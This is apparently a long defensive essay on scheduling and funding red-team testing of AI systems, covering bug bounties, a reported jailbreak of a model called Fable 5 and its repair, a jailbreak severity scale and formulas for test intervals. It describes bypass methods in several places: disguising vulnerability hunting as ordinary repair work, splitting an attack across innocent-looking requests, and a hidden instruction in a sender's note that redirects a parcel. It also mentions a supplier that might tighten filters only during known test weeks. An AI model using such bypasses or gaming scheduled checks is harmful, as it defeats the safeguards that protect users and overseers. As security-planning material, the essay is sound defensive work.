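In March curl began accepting reports on HackerOne again, without paying for them. Volume rose to about twice the 2025 rate, and quality also improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the flood of bad reports, and many of the other reports described real bugs that weren't security problems. Nearly all the reports seemed to involve AI. Ending the payments may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but AI tools also improved in those months, so it isn't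 clear how much each contributed.

Good reports can overwhelm a team as easily as bad ones. By May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024 (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). In October it got about ten a day for a while, and Stenberg spent most of a week sorting them (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). From 26 October, the project asked people to report less serious weaknesses in public, where more people could help. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this a survival strategy and acknowledges that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those weaknesses.

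On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which pays between $100 and $31,337. Google said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had complained of invented bugs as early as March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, also paused new reports in 2026, which SecurityWeek linked to an influx of AI-assisted research.

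Google's reports might have been worse because Google still paid for them and curl did not, but two programmes are too few to tell. Ending rewards did not stop the flood of reports to curl, whose busiest period came more than eight months after its last bounty closed.

A bounty can close with little warning, which is the most important fact for anyone planning a testing schedule. Google doesn't expect to give an update on its open-source programme until the first quarter of 2027. An operator that relied on such a bounty between expert tests would suddenly have no cover. The schedule should therefore include a replacement in case the bounty closes, such as an extra adaptive test within a month.

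Some of the flood is avoidable. In late October, curl applied to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says other people with similar tools would probably have reported them separately. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, the team considered five of the 45 to be confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs. The scan still created a lot of work, but the reports arrived in one batch, with no duplicates from rival reporters and no rewards to pay. When the service sent 25 more in December, the team left them until after its next release (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 5 December 2026).

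The owner of an AI system can do the same by running the common automated attack tools before opening a bounty and listing what they find as already known. The bounty money then goes to attacks those tools miss.

An advantage of reports about AI systems over reports about software is that a program can usually replay an attack on a chatbot by resending its text. The owner can require every report to include the exact messages, the version and the settings, then replay the attack ten times before anyone reads the explanation. Invented attacks will fail, and the owner can group near-copies with earlier reports. Replaying works less well when an attack on an agent depends on a particular web page or mailbox, so the reporter should then supply a copy of the whole set-up.

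People still have to judge whether a working attack matters. Stenberg complains that AI tools produce strange combinations of settings that nobody would use. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a 40-message conversation that gets it to swear. A bounty that names the harms it pays for, such as an unauthorised refund, will receive fewer such reports. Limiting how many reports each person can have open at once would also help, as the curl project does with proposed code changes, where the limit is two per contributor.

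Curl's decision to handle minor weaknesses in public is riskier to copy, because anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chat window within minutes, while the fix may require retraining. Public handling might be reasonable for an attack that makes a shopping assistant rude, but not for one that gives access to other people's orders.

### When nobody reports anything

A bug bounty may get no reports because people tried hard and failed, because they lost interest, or because they found a flaw and kept it to themselves. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that the system is secure. The number of hours people spent is the best way to tell the first two explanations apart.

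If every hour of work has the same chance of producing a successful attack, and people spend *T* hours without producing one, the owner can be 95% confident only that a successful attack takes an average of at least *T*/3 hours. In Anthropic's first bounty, people spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which supports a minimum average of about 1,000 hours. If a bounty attracts 20 hours of work in a quarter, the minimum is less than seven hours, which one determined person could work in a day. The formula is only a rough check because an expert's hour counts for more than a beginner's.

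An owner that doesn't know how many hours participants have spent can use logged attempts instead, looking at the trend as well as the total. If attempts have fallen by 90% since launch and finds have stopped, participants have probably lost interest in the bounty. If attempts are steady and come from both new and returning participants, a lack of finds is much stronger evidence that the system resists attack.

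Planting weaknesses is a more direct check. Researchers have planted bugs in software to compare testing programs, and an owner could do something similar in a bounty. For example, a concert hall could give participants a separate copy of its ticket assistant with five planted weaknesses, each of which reveals a harmless code word, and pay for these like any other find. If participants report four of the five within a month, they are paying attention and have a good chance of finding similar real weaknesses. If they report none, a month without other finds is very weak evidence that the assistant is secure. The planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the owner should vary them and not treat four out of five as an exact detection probability.

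No log can show a find that someone keeps to themselves. They may sell it, use it or save it for a larger prize. Prize rules can make this more or less likely. If only a universal jailbreak is sure to earn a reward, someone with a partial one has a reason to hold it back while trying to complete it. Fixed payments for partial finds would get them reported earlier. Slow replies probably discourage early reporting, and Maillart and colleagues recommend making reporting and payment as easy as possible so that fewer people turn to the black market.

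If a bounty is no longer bringing in reports and the logs show little effort to attack the system, the owner could, before raising the prize, invite people who have never attacked it and tell them what has changed since the last campaign. If few accept, the owner would do better to spend the unused prize money on a few days of expert testing, where it can at least set how many hours the testers work.

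## Repairing a weakness and testing the repair

When someone reports a weakness, the operator has to reproduce the attack, grade it, check which other versions have the same weakness, repair the weakness, test the repair and add the attack to the fixed test suite. Anthropic had to do most of this in public in June 2026, after a report about Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model.

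The first step is to reproduce the attack, because some reports are wrong. SecurityWeek describes a separate public claim about Fable 5. Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It is easy to mistake which model answered, because when its filters flag a request, Fable 5 usually passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Whoever reproduces an attack should record which model answered, its version and the settings, and should repeat the attack often enough to estimate its success rate, which is needed to tell later how much the repair helped.

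### Three days of public use

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted partners. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its filters had to block dangerous cyber work that the model could do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a bounty run before launch with Gray Swan, which hosts red-teaming competitions. By 5 June the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attacks worked, each on one of the simpler tasks. By the rule for bounties without finds, this supports an estimate that the crowd would need at least 330 hours or so, on average, to find a universal jailbreak. But the crowd attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Participants also had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation,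 and could not rewind a conversation after a block. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private bounty on Fable 5 itself succeeded.

AISI's testers got further. Within hours, they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent to complete several malicious steps, but they couldn't reliably get it through a long task. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

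Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a simpler bypass. Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in code, but it revealed them when the researchers described the task as ordinary repair work. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. That evening the government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

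The bypass was therefore available to the public for about three days. Many hours of earlier testing had missed this simple method, probably because testers in most of those tests had to make the model complete attacks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Amazon's method instead produced defensive work that the filters blocked only as a precaution.

### The dispute over severity

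In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks found it hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

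Anthropic called the bypass narrow and tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, argued that there had been no real bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. They argued that other models could do similar work and that the controls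 took good tools away from defenders.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the flaws described in Amazon's report. But according to Moussouris, those flaws were either publicly known or planted by the researchers, so it is not surprising that weaker models could find them too. The comparison does not show whether the same approach would have made Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. To find out, a tester would have to try the approach on code containing such flaws.

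The officials also complained about Anthropic's response, and that complaint has some merit even if the bypass was minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An operator can often block one kind of request for a few days while people argue about how serious the weakness is. The operator should decide in advance who has the authority to do this, because 90 minutes is too little time to work that out.

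### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

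CAISI tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In that account, Anthropic does not report how many hours CAISI spent or which methods it used. Because the verdict covers both versions, it also gives little indication of how much the repair strengthened the safeguards.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. At launch, before the repair, Fable 5 passed requests to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2026), but that figure includes correctly flagged requests.

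Even a small increase in false alarms can affect many people, because attacks are rare. If one coding request in 10,000 is an attack and a repair wrongly flags one more harmless request in every 100, it will block about 100 more harmless requests for each attack it faces. Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Passing a flagged request to another model is less disruptive than refusing it, but the user still gets a weaker answer.

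Anthropic later narrowed several of its filters. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September.

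Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that all users may now ask the model to look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, where the person looking is more likely to be an attacker. Less than 12 weeks after the shutdown, Anthropic was openly allowing much of the work that had led to it. This is consistent with the company's view that the bypass was minor, but the company also wrote the new policy, so the policy is not independent evidence. By the time of the new policy, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

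### Grading a weakness

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large time saving for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
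| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many tries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if no repair is likely soon, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open weakness, or if it has produced something dangerous enough to matter by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

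If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Amazon's bypass was easy to use, and after the press coverage it was easy to find. On Anthropic's evidence it would still be CJS-0, because other models could do the same. Officials who saw it as giving access to a cyberweapon would presumably have scored the gain much higher. A shared scale would have made the disagreement clearer without settling it. Anthropic wrote this scale and was also a party to the dispute.

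*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of four measures. One is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Measuring depth would be a useful addition, since AISI's attack on Fable 5 became more dangerous as it moved from single answers to several steps by an agent.

A grade can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that revealed it would be graded CJS-0. Grades can also rise, for example when someone publishes a technique that only a trusted reporter had known. Each grade therefore needs a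 date, and the operator should review it when the technique becomes public, when the system gets a new tool or when other tools gain the same ability.

### Deadlines for repair and retest

Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. The deadlines below are a judgment about what would be reasonable and do not come from Anthropic's draft.

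| Grade | Temporary protection | Repair that has passed its tests | Fresh attack on the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-4 | Within hours, even if it means switching the feature off | Before the feature returns | Weekly for a month |
| CJS-3 | Within a day | Within two weeks | After one month and three months |
| CJS-2 | Within a week | Within a month | After three months |
| CJS-1 | Not needed | Next release, or within three months | At the next scheduled test |
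| CJS-0 | Not needed | Optional | Not needed, but review the grade every quarter |

The deadlines should run from when someone reproduces the attack, even if people haven't yet agreed on its grade. If they disagree, the operator can act on the higher grade for a fixed period, such as three days, and use that time to test what other tools can do.

The scale is for cyberattacks, but its questions also work for other systems if "capability gain" is taken to mean the harm an attacker could not otherwise do. Suppose a parcel company's assistant can change delivery addresses, and a hidden instruction in a sender's note makes it redirect a stranger's parcel. The attacker gains something valuable, and the trick works on any parcel and needs little skill. A sensible grade would be CJS-3 while only the reporter knows the trick, and CJS-4 if it becomes public.

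Some weaknesses have no good repair, because the attacker and the honest user ask for the same thing. Moussouris thought this was true of Amazon's bypass, and the extra harmless requests that the new classifier flagged partly support that view. The operator can then limit who may make the request. For Fable 5, Anthropic expects to block penetration testing and similar work until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Otherwise, the operator may have to accept the weakness, and should then record the reason and a review date.

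### Why replaying the attack is not enough

The obvious way to test a repair is to run the reported attack again. PCI DSS requires a repeat test after a fix, and for an ordinary software flaw a replay can tell the tester a lot. With a language model, the repair may have taught the system to recognise one piece of text. The parcel company's results could look like this:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
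|---|---|---|
| Reported attack succeeds | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Variants that the repair team had seen succeed | 90 of 200 (45%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Variants that the repair team had not seen succeed | 90 of 200 (45%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Assistant refuses a genuine change of address | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

The third row shows that most of the weakness is still there, and the fourth shows that the repair has created a new problem. If 2,000 customers a day ask for a genuine change of address, the assistant now turns away about 140 more of them. A team that checked only the first row would miss both problems. Even that row is weak evidence that the repair worked, because no successes in 50 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

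Real defences have failed in this way, as Meta SecAlign did against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. Before Fable 5's launch, the firm Trajectory Labs had a jailbreak for an earlier version of the safeguards. Anthropic reports that the firm took five days to adapt it to the launch version, and that the adapted jailbreak could still be used to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The new safeguards had slowed the attack without stopping it, and a one-day retest would probably have missed that it could still succeed.

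Attackers can also avoid a filter by splitting an attack across several requests. Trajectory Labs later spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that ten of them used this method, with each request looking defensive or educational. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but only after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would make the capability gain from using it small. A repair test should still include split requests, because a filter that checks each message separately may miss the attack.

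### Training on a few examples

Developers can reduce the problem by training on many versions of an attack as soon as they learn of it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues gave a language model one example of each attack strategy, had it write many similar attacks, and trained an input filter on them. The best filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on less similar ones. HaloGuard 2.0's weekly retraining applies a similar idea.

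These methods are useful as temporary protection because they can work within days and need few reports. But a 15-fold reduction could mean that the success rate falls from 30% to 2%, which is little protection against someone who can try many times. The generated attacks may also resemble each other more than they resemble what people will try next. The team should therefore test the filter on variants from another source, preferably a person or an unrelated model.

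### A test for the repair

A routinely retrained classifier usually needs to be tested only on the fixed suite. A classifier that repairs a reported weakness needs more testing, because at least one person already knows where to attack it. This test should have four parts and compare the old and new versions side by side.

The team repeats the reported attack at least as many times as it did when reproducing it, so that the success rates before and after the repair are comparable.

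Some variants of the attack should keep the harmful request and change the disguise, and others should keep the disguise and change the request. The parcel company could also move the hidden instruction from the sender's note to an email, translate it, or spread it over several messages. A tester should withhold about half of the variants from the people making the repair.

Someone who did not make the repair should attack it with full knowledge of how it works, because the person who wrote a filter has usually already tested every route they thought of. For the two highest grades, the attacker should get more time than the original attack took, and the operator should consider using an outside firm. Anthropic has promised that after significant jailbreaks it will share new safeguards with the government for independent testing.

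**Harmless use.** Invented harmless requests are a start, but real ones make a better test. To test Fable 5.1, Anthropic took cyber-related sessions from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many the new filters would block. Sessions from models with looser filters are useful because people may stop making requests that a strict filter keeps refusing. The operator should set the largest acceptable increase in blocked harmless requests before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the repair.

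The parcel company's filter would fail this test. A better repair would be to require customers to log in and confirm each change of address themselves. The assistant could then not redirect a parcel on its own, however an attacker worded the instruction. Honest customers would face one extra step, and testers could concentrate on whether an attacker can trick the assistant into describing the change misleadingly. Limiting what a successful attack can do is often more reliable than trying to recognise every attack, though it does not work when the harm is the chatbot's answer itself.

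### Other versions and the fixed suite

The grade should also cover every other system that shares the weakness, including older versions that customers still use, fine-tuned copies and other products behind the same filter. A repair may reach these systems at different times. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own products on 1 July but had not yet restored it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Filters can also differ between products, so the team should run the repair test on each route customers use to reach the model, not only the one in the original report.

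Once the repair passes, the team should add the attack, its variants and the matching harmless requests to the fixed suite. Each entry should name the rule that the attack breaks, because the rule may change. In June, getting Fable 5 to find flaws in source code counted as a bypass, but in September Fable 5.1 was supposed to do it. A suite that kept the old definition would report this deliberate policy change as a serious regression. When a rule changes, the team should update the expected result and rescore the saved answers from earlier versions. If the test itself changes, the team needs to rerun it on the older versions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated attack test, added seven and upgraded the grader, then reran the test on Fable 5 and two other models.

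## Setting the interval and dividing the effort

Each report or repair warrants its own test, but operators also need to schedule tests for weaknesses that nobody has reported. Frequent testing is expensive, while long gaps leave weaknesses open. With rough estimates of the expense and the harm, an operator can work out which interval minimizes their total.

### A formula for the interval

Suppose a property company has an AI agent that reads tenants' email and pays contractors. New weaknesses appear at random at an average rate *r*, and each costs the company *c* per day while it stays open. A test costs *K* and finds each open weakness with probability *p*. The company tests every *T* days.

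On average, a new weakness appears halfway between two tests, so it waits *T*/2 for the next one. Every test that misses it adds another *T* days. If the chance of finding it is the same each time, an average of 1/*p* − 1 tests miss it before one succeeds. The mean exposure time is therefore

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

With perfect tests, this is half an interval. With tests that find half of the open weaknesses, it is one and a half intervals.

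The company pays *K*/*T* a day for testing and loses *r* × *c* × *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) a day to open weaknesses. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(*K* / (*r* × *c* × (1/*p* − 1/2)))

Suppose a test costs $40,000 and finds half of the open weaknesses, six new weaknesses appear each year, and each one costs $2,000 a day while it stays open. The cheapest interval between tests is then about 28 days. If each test found every open weakness, it would be about 49 days. These inputs are illustrative, as are the costs in the table.

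| Interval | Testing per year | Losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $1.04 million | $0.25 million | $1.30 million |
| 28 days | $0.52 million | $0.50 million | $1.03 million |
| 91 days | $0.16 million | $1.64 million | $1.80 million |
| 365 days | $0.04 million | $6.57 million | $6.61 million |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, misestimating *r* or *c* by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two. This helps because few operators know either number well.

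The formula adapts work from the 1960s by Barlow and Proschan on when to inspect machines that can fail without anyone noticing. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter that reviews their results, gives an approximate interval of √(2*K*/(*r* × *c*)) for inspections that never miss a failure, which is the formula above with *p* = 1. A standard rule for how often a business should reorder stock has the same form.

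Planning more elaborate than a calendar with change triggers may gain little. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reviews studies of single structural components, in which similarly simple plans, based on fixed inspection dates or a risk threshold, cost about as little as schedules from advanced optimisation methods.

The rate of new weaknesses may also vary during the year. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* allows the frequency of checks to change over time. If losses grow steadily with exposure, the best frequency rises with the square root of the failure rate. For example, if weaknesses appear four times as fast during a month with many updates, the company should test twice as often that month.

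The formula includes losses only until a test finds the weakness, but losses continue until someone repairs it. If each repair takes two weeks, the company loses another $168,000 a year whatever interval it chooses. It might therefore gain more from faster repairs than from extra tests.

### How much one test finds

The detection probability *p* is hard to estimate because it depends on the testers as well as the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists team composition, instructions, the number of attack rounds and access to tools among the factors that can change a red team's results.

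In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to attack a university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices for up to ten hours each. The professionals found 49 distinct weaknesses between them, but each found only 3 to 13. The average was about seven, or 14% of the group's total, and the true share was lower still because the group missed some weaknesses too. A tester might find a larger share of a chatbot's weaknesses, because a chatbot is much smaller than this network. Most penetration tests also last longer, at one or two weeks. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that one expert will find half of a system's weaknesses in a day.

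Suppose each tester has an independent 14% chance of finding any given weakness. Sending one tester every ten days would give a mean exposure of 66 days, and sending five together every 50 days would give 69. The total number of hours matters much more than how the operator spreads them. Every test also takes set-up work, such as writing the brief and arranging access, which is a reason to run fewer, larger tests.

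AI attackers also miss weaknesses when run only once. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes et al., 2026) tested AI penetration-testing agents on three applications with 108 known weaknesses, and no agent found them all in one run. Pooling three runs nearly doubled the share that one agent found. For another agent using the same model, pooling added so many false reports that the combined score fell below its single-run average. Repeated runs are therefore useful only if somebody can check the results without much effort.

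In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 made three attempts to find each of six software bugs. It succeeded in 5 of the 18 attempts and never found three of the bugs. If every attempt had the same 28% chance of success, the model would still miss about two of the six bugs by chance, so the misses could be bad luck or bugs the model can't reliably find. Each attempt cost about $3.40, so more runs would be a cheap way to find out which.

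### Why running a fixed suite more often does not help

The formula assumes that a weakness missed in one test has the same chance of discovery in the next. This is roughly true when new people try new ideas. It fails for a fixed suite, because every run will miss a weakness that none of the stored attacks can reveal.

Suppose a suite covers half of the agent's weaknesses and the company runs it daily. The suite would find that half within about a day and never find the others, even if the company ran it every hour. Putting *p* = 0.5 into the formula would wrongly give a mean exposure of 1.5 days.

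Human tests have a milder version of this problem. If each test has a 90% chance of finding each weakness in one half of the set and a 10% chance of finding each in the other half, the average chance is 50%. But with a test every 28 days, the mean exposure is about 142 days, compared with 42 days if every weakness had a 50% chance of being found, because the difficult weaknesses stay open for so long. A new team or method that could raise the 10% would be more useful than testing more often.

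A suite is still worth running before a release. If it catches half of the new weaknesses at negligible cost before users get the update, only three a year are left for the human tests to find. The cheapest interval between human tests then grows from 28 days to about 40, and the total yearly cost falls from $1.03 million to about $725,000.

The longer interval is right only if the experts find the remaining weaknesses as easily as before. The suite removes known problems, so the ones it misses may be harder to find. If the experts have a 30% chance of finding them, the best interval is 29 days, almost the same as without a suite. Before the company cancels any tests, it should measure what its experts find after the suite has run.

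### Weaknesses that arrive with updates

When most weaknesses arrive with updates, the timing of tests can matter as much as their number. Suppose the company releases an update every 28 days, every new weakness arrives with one, and experts test each version once, finding half of the weaknesses present. The mean exposure is 28 days if they test just before users get the version, 42 days if they test two weeks after release, and 56 days if they test on the version's last day in use.

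The company should therefore move its scheduled tests to coincide with important releases. It still needs a maximum gap between tests, because attackers learn between releases and providers can change a model without announcing it. If a release is delayed by two months, the test should go ahead on the existing version.

### Harms too grave to price

Some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, have no sensible daily price. For these, an operator can instead set the longest mean exposure it will accept and divide that by 1/*p* − 1/2 to get the test interval, where *p* is the share of open weaknesses each test finds. With a 30-day limit and tests that find half of the open weaknesses, it has to test every 20 days.

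Inspection theory has a similar approach for emergency equipment. Nakagawa (1980) considered a standby generator that might have failed unnoticed before a power cut. *Inspection Policies* describes choosing the longest interval between inspections that keeps the chance of such a failure below a set limit.

A limit on the average exposure time still allows some long exposures. If tests run every 20 days and each finds half of the open weaknesses, one weakness in eight stays open for more than 60 days. If six new weaknesses appear each year, at least one undiscovered weakness is open about 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require testing roughly every two days. For grave harms, a second barrier that does not share the first one's weaknesses is likely to be more practical than testing that often.

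### Unannounced tests

Inspecting on regular dates minimises the average delay, but a supplier that knew when an inspection was coming could tighten its filters for that week and relax them afterwards.

Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, studied inspections of people who want to hide what they are doing, such as taxpayers who pay only when they expect a check. If inspections occur randomly at a constant average rate, the mean delay before the next one equals the average interval between inspections, twice the mean delay when inspections are evenly spaced.

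For AI tests, unpredictable dates increase exposure proportionally less because much of the exposure comes from tests that miss. With a test every 28 days on average and a detection probability of 50%, regular dates give a mean exposure of 42 days and completely random dates give 56. A compromise is to wait 14 days after each test, then add a random delay that averages another 14. This gives a mean exposure of about 45.5 days, 8% more than regular dates.

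The compromise, a fixed wait followed by a random one, also did well in a game about computer security. In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues had an attacker and a defender compete for control of a system. Either could take control at any time, with a deduction from their score for each move, but neither could see who had control until they moved. Against an attacker who learned nothing about the defender's moves, evenly spaced moves with a random start beat other schedules with the same average rate. An attacker who could learn when the defender last moved could predict evenly spaced moves and strike just after them, so random gaps worked better. In simulations, the compromise did better still.

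A defender's move in the game always restores control, whereas a test of an AI system can miss the weakness. Predictable dates are not always a mistake. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) found that regular moves could be a best response even when the attacker could watch the defender, provided that both had limited resources. Surprise is most useful when a supplier or the operator's own staff could prepare for a test. If nobody outside the testing team knows the dates and nobody on it has a reason to cheat, regular dates are simpler and slightly better.

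### Dividing the budget

A team planning retests also has to divide its money among the fixed suite, automated attackers, experts and bounties. The number of weaknesses each method finds is a poor guide, because it ignores severity. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) describes 75 confirmed weaknesses in six ordinary web applications. Automated code analysis alone found 28, automated attacks on the running applications alone found 24, manual testing alone found 11, and more than one method found the other 12. Although manual testing alone found the fewest, it confirmed the most severe weakness, which let an attacker take over any user's account. No automated scanner had shown that this attack was possible.

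The fixed suite should be funded first because it keeps experts from spending expensive hours on known attacks. Developers whose models fail against known techniques, as two of the four in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* did, should fix those failures before they hire anyone to look for subtler ones.

Automated attackers come next if the goal and route of attack are clear. Otherwise, experts matter most. Lin and colleagues estimated that one version of their AI agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Both figures are probably too low. The $60 appears to be an average salary divided by working hours, without overheads, and the $18 leaves out the people who check the agent's reports, only 55% of which were valid for that version. Lin and colleagues paid their human participants roughly $200 an hour ($2,000 each for about ten hours), which is probably closer to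 what an operator would pay.

Bounties suit operators that can handle a steady flow of reports. Since discoveries usually decline after launch, the money is best spent on campaigns after major changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends bounties as a complement to formal penetration tests, and penetration tests as a complement to in-house security work. An operator with no security staff should therefore pay someone to maintain its test suite and fix flaws before it offers bounties.

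### A small firm's support chatbot

A bicycle parts shop rents a model to answer customers' questions. The chatbot can read the shop's help pages but cannot see orders or issue refunds. The shop's security testing budget is $10,000. Suppose four weaknesses appear each year, each costs $5 a day in staff time and undeserved discounts, and a $3,000 test finds half of them. The cheapest interval between tests is then about 191 days, so the shop plans two expert tests a year.

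| Work | Regular dates | Triggers | Hours per year | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Weekly | Any edit to the system prompt | 16 | 10% |
| Automated adaptive attack | Quarterly | New model version, language or data source; unexplained change at the provider | 16 | 10% |
| Hired expert | Every six months | None, unless the chatbot gets a new tool | 40 | 60% |
| Reserve | None | Serious report, or a repair that needs testing | Up to 13 | 20% |

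The hours are based on rates of $50 an hour for staff and $150 for the expert. The budget for the suite and the automated attacks also includes a little computing. The shop offers no bounty because it has nobody to sort the reports, but it should publish an address where people can report problems.

Published prices are only a rough guide to what the expert would charge. *VulnBot* (2025) gives a range of $700 to $5,999 for scanning web applications and an average of about ten days for a penetration test, but these figures are for ordinary software. If $3,000 twice a year is too much, testing once a year would raise the combined cost of testing and losses by only about $2,500. Annual testing is a reasonable choice for a chatbot that can do so little harm.

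The schedule would no longer be suitable if the shop let the chatbot issue refunds. Before making that change, the shop would need a full human test and a new estimate of the daily loss.

### An agent with email and payment access

The property company's suite catches half of its agent's new weaknesses before release, so the company plans nine expert tests a year, about 40 days apart. Each test costs $40,000 and takes 200 hours, or a little under two weeks for a team of three. The total budget is $600,000.

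| Work | Regular dates | Triggers | Hours per year | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Nightly | Every release | 250 | 5% |
| Automated adaptive attack | Every two weeks | New model version, fine-tuning or attack technique | 300 | 10% |
| Hired experts | About every 40 days | New payment tool or new source of outside messages | 1,800 | 60% |
| Bounty | Four campaigns a year | Major change that has passed the company's own tests | 300 to check reports | 15% |
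| Reserve | None | Severe report, failed repair or sudden closure of the bounty | 300 | 10% |

Experts cost $200 an hour and staff cost $100. About $60,000 of the bounty budget is for prizes. Most triggered expert tests should replace the next scheduled test; otherwise, the company will soon exceed its budget.

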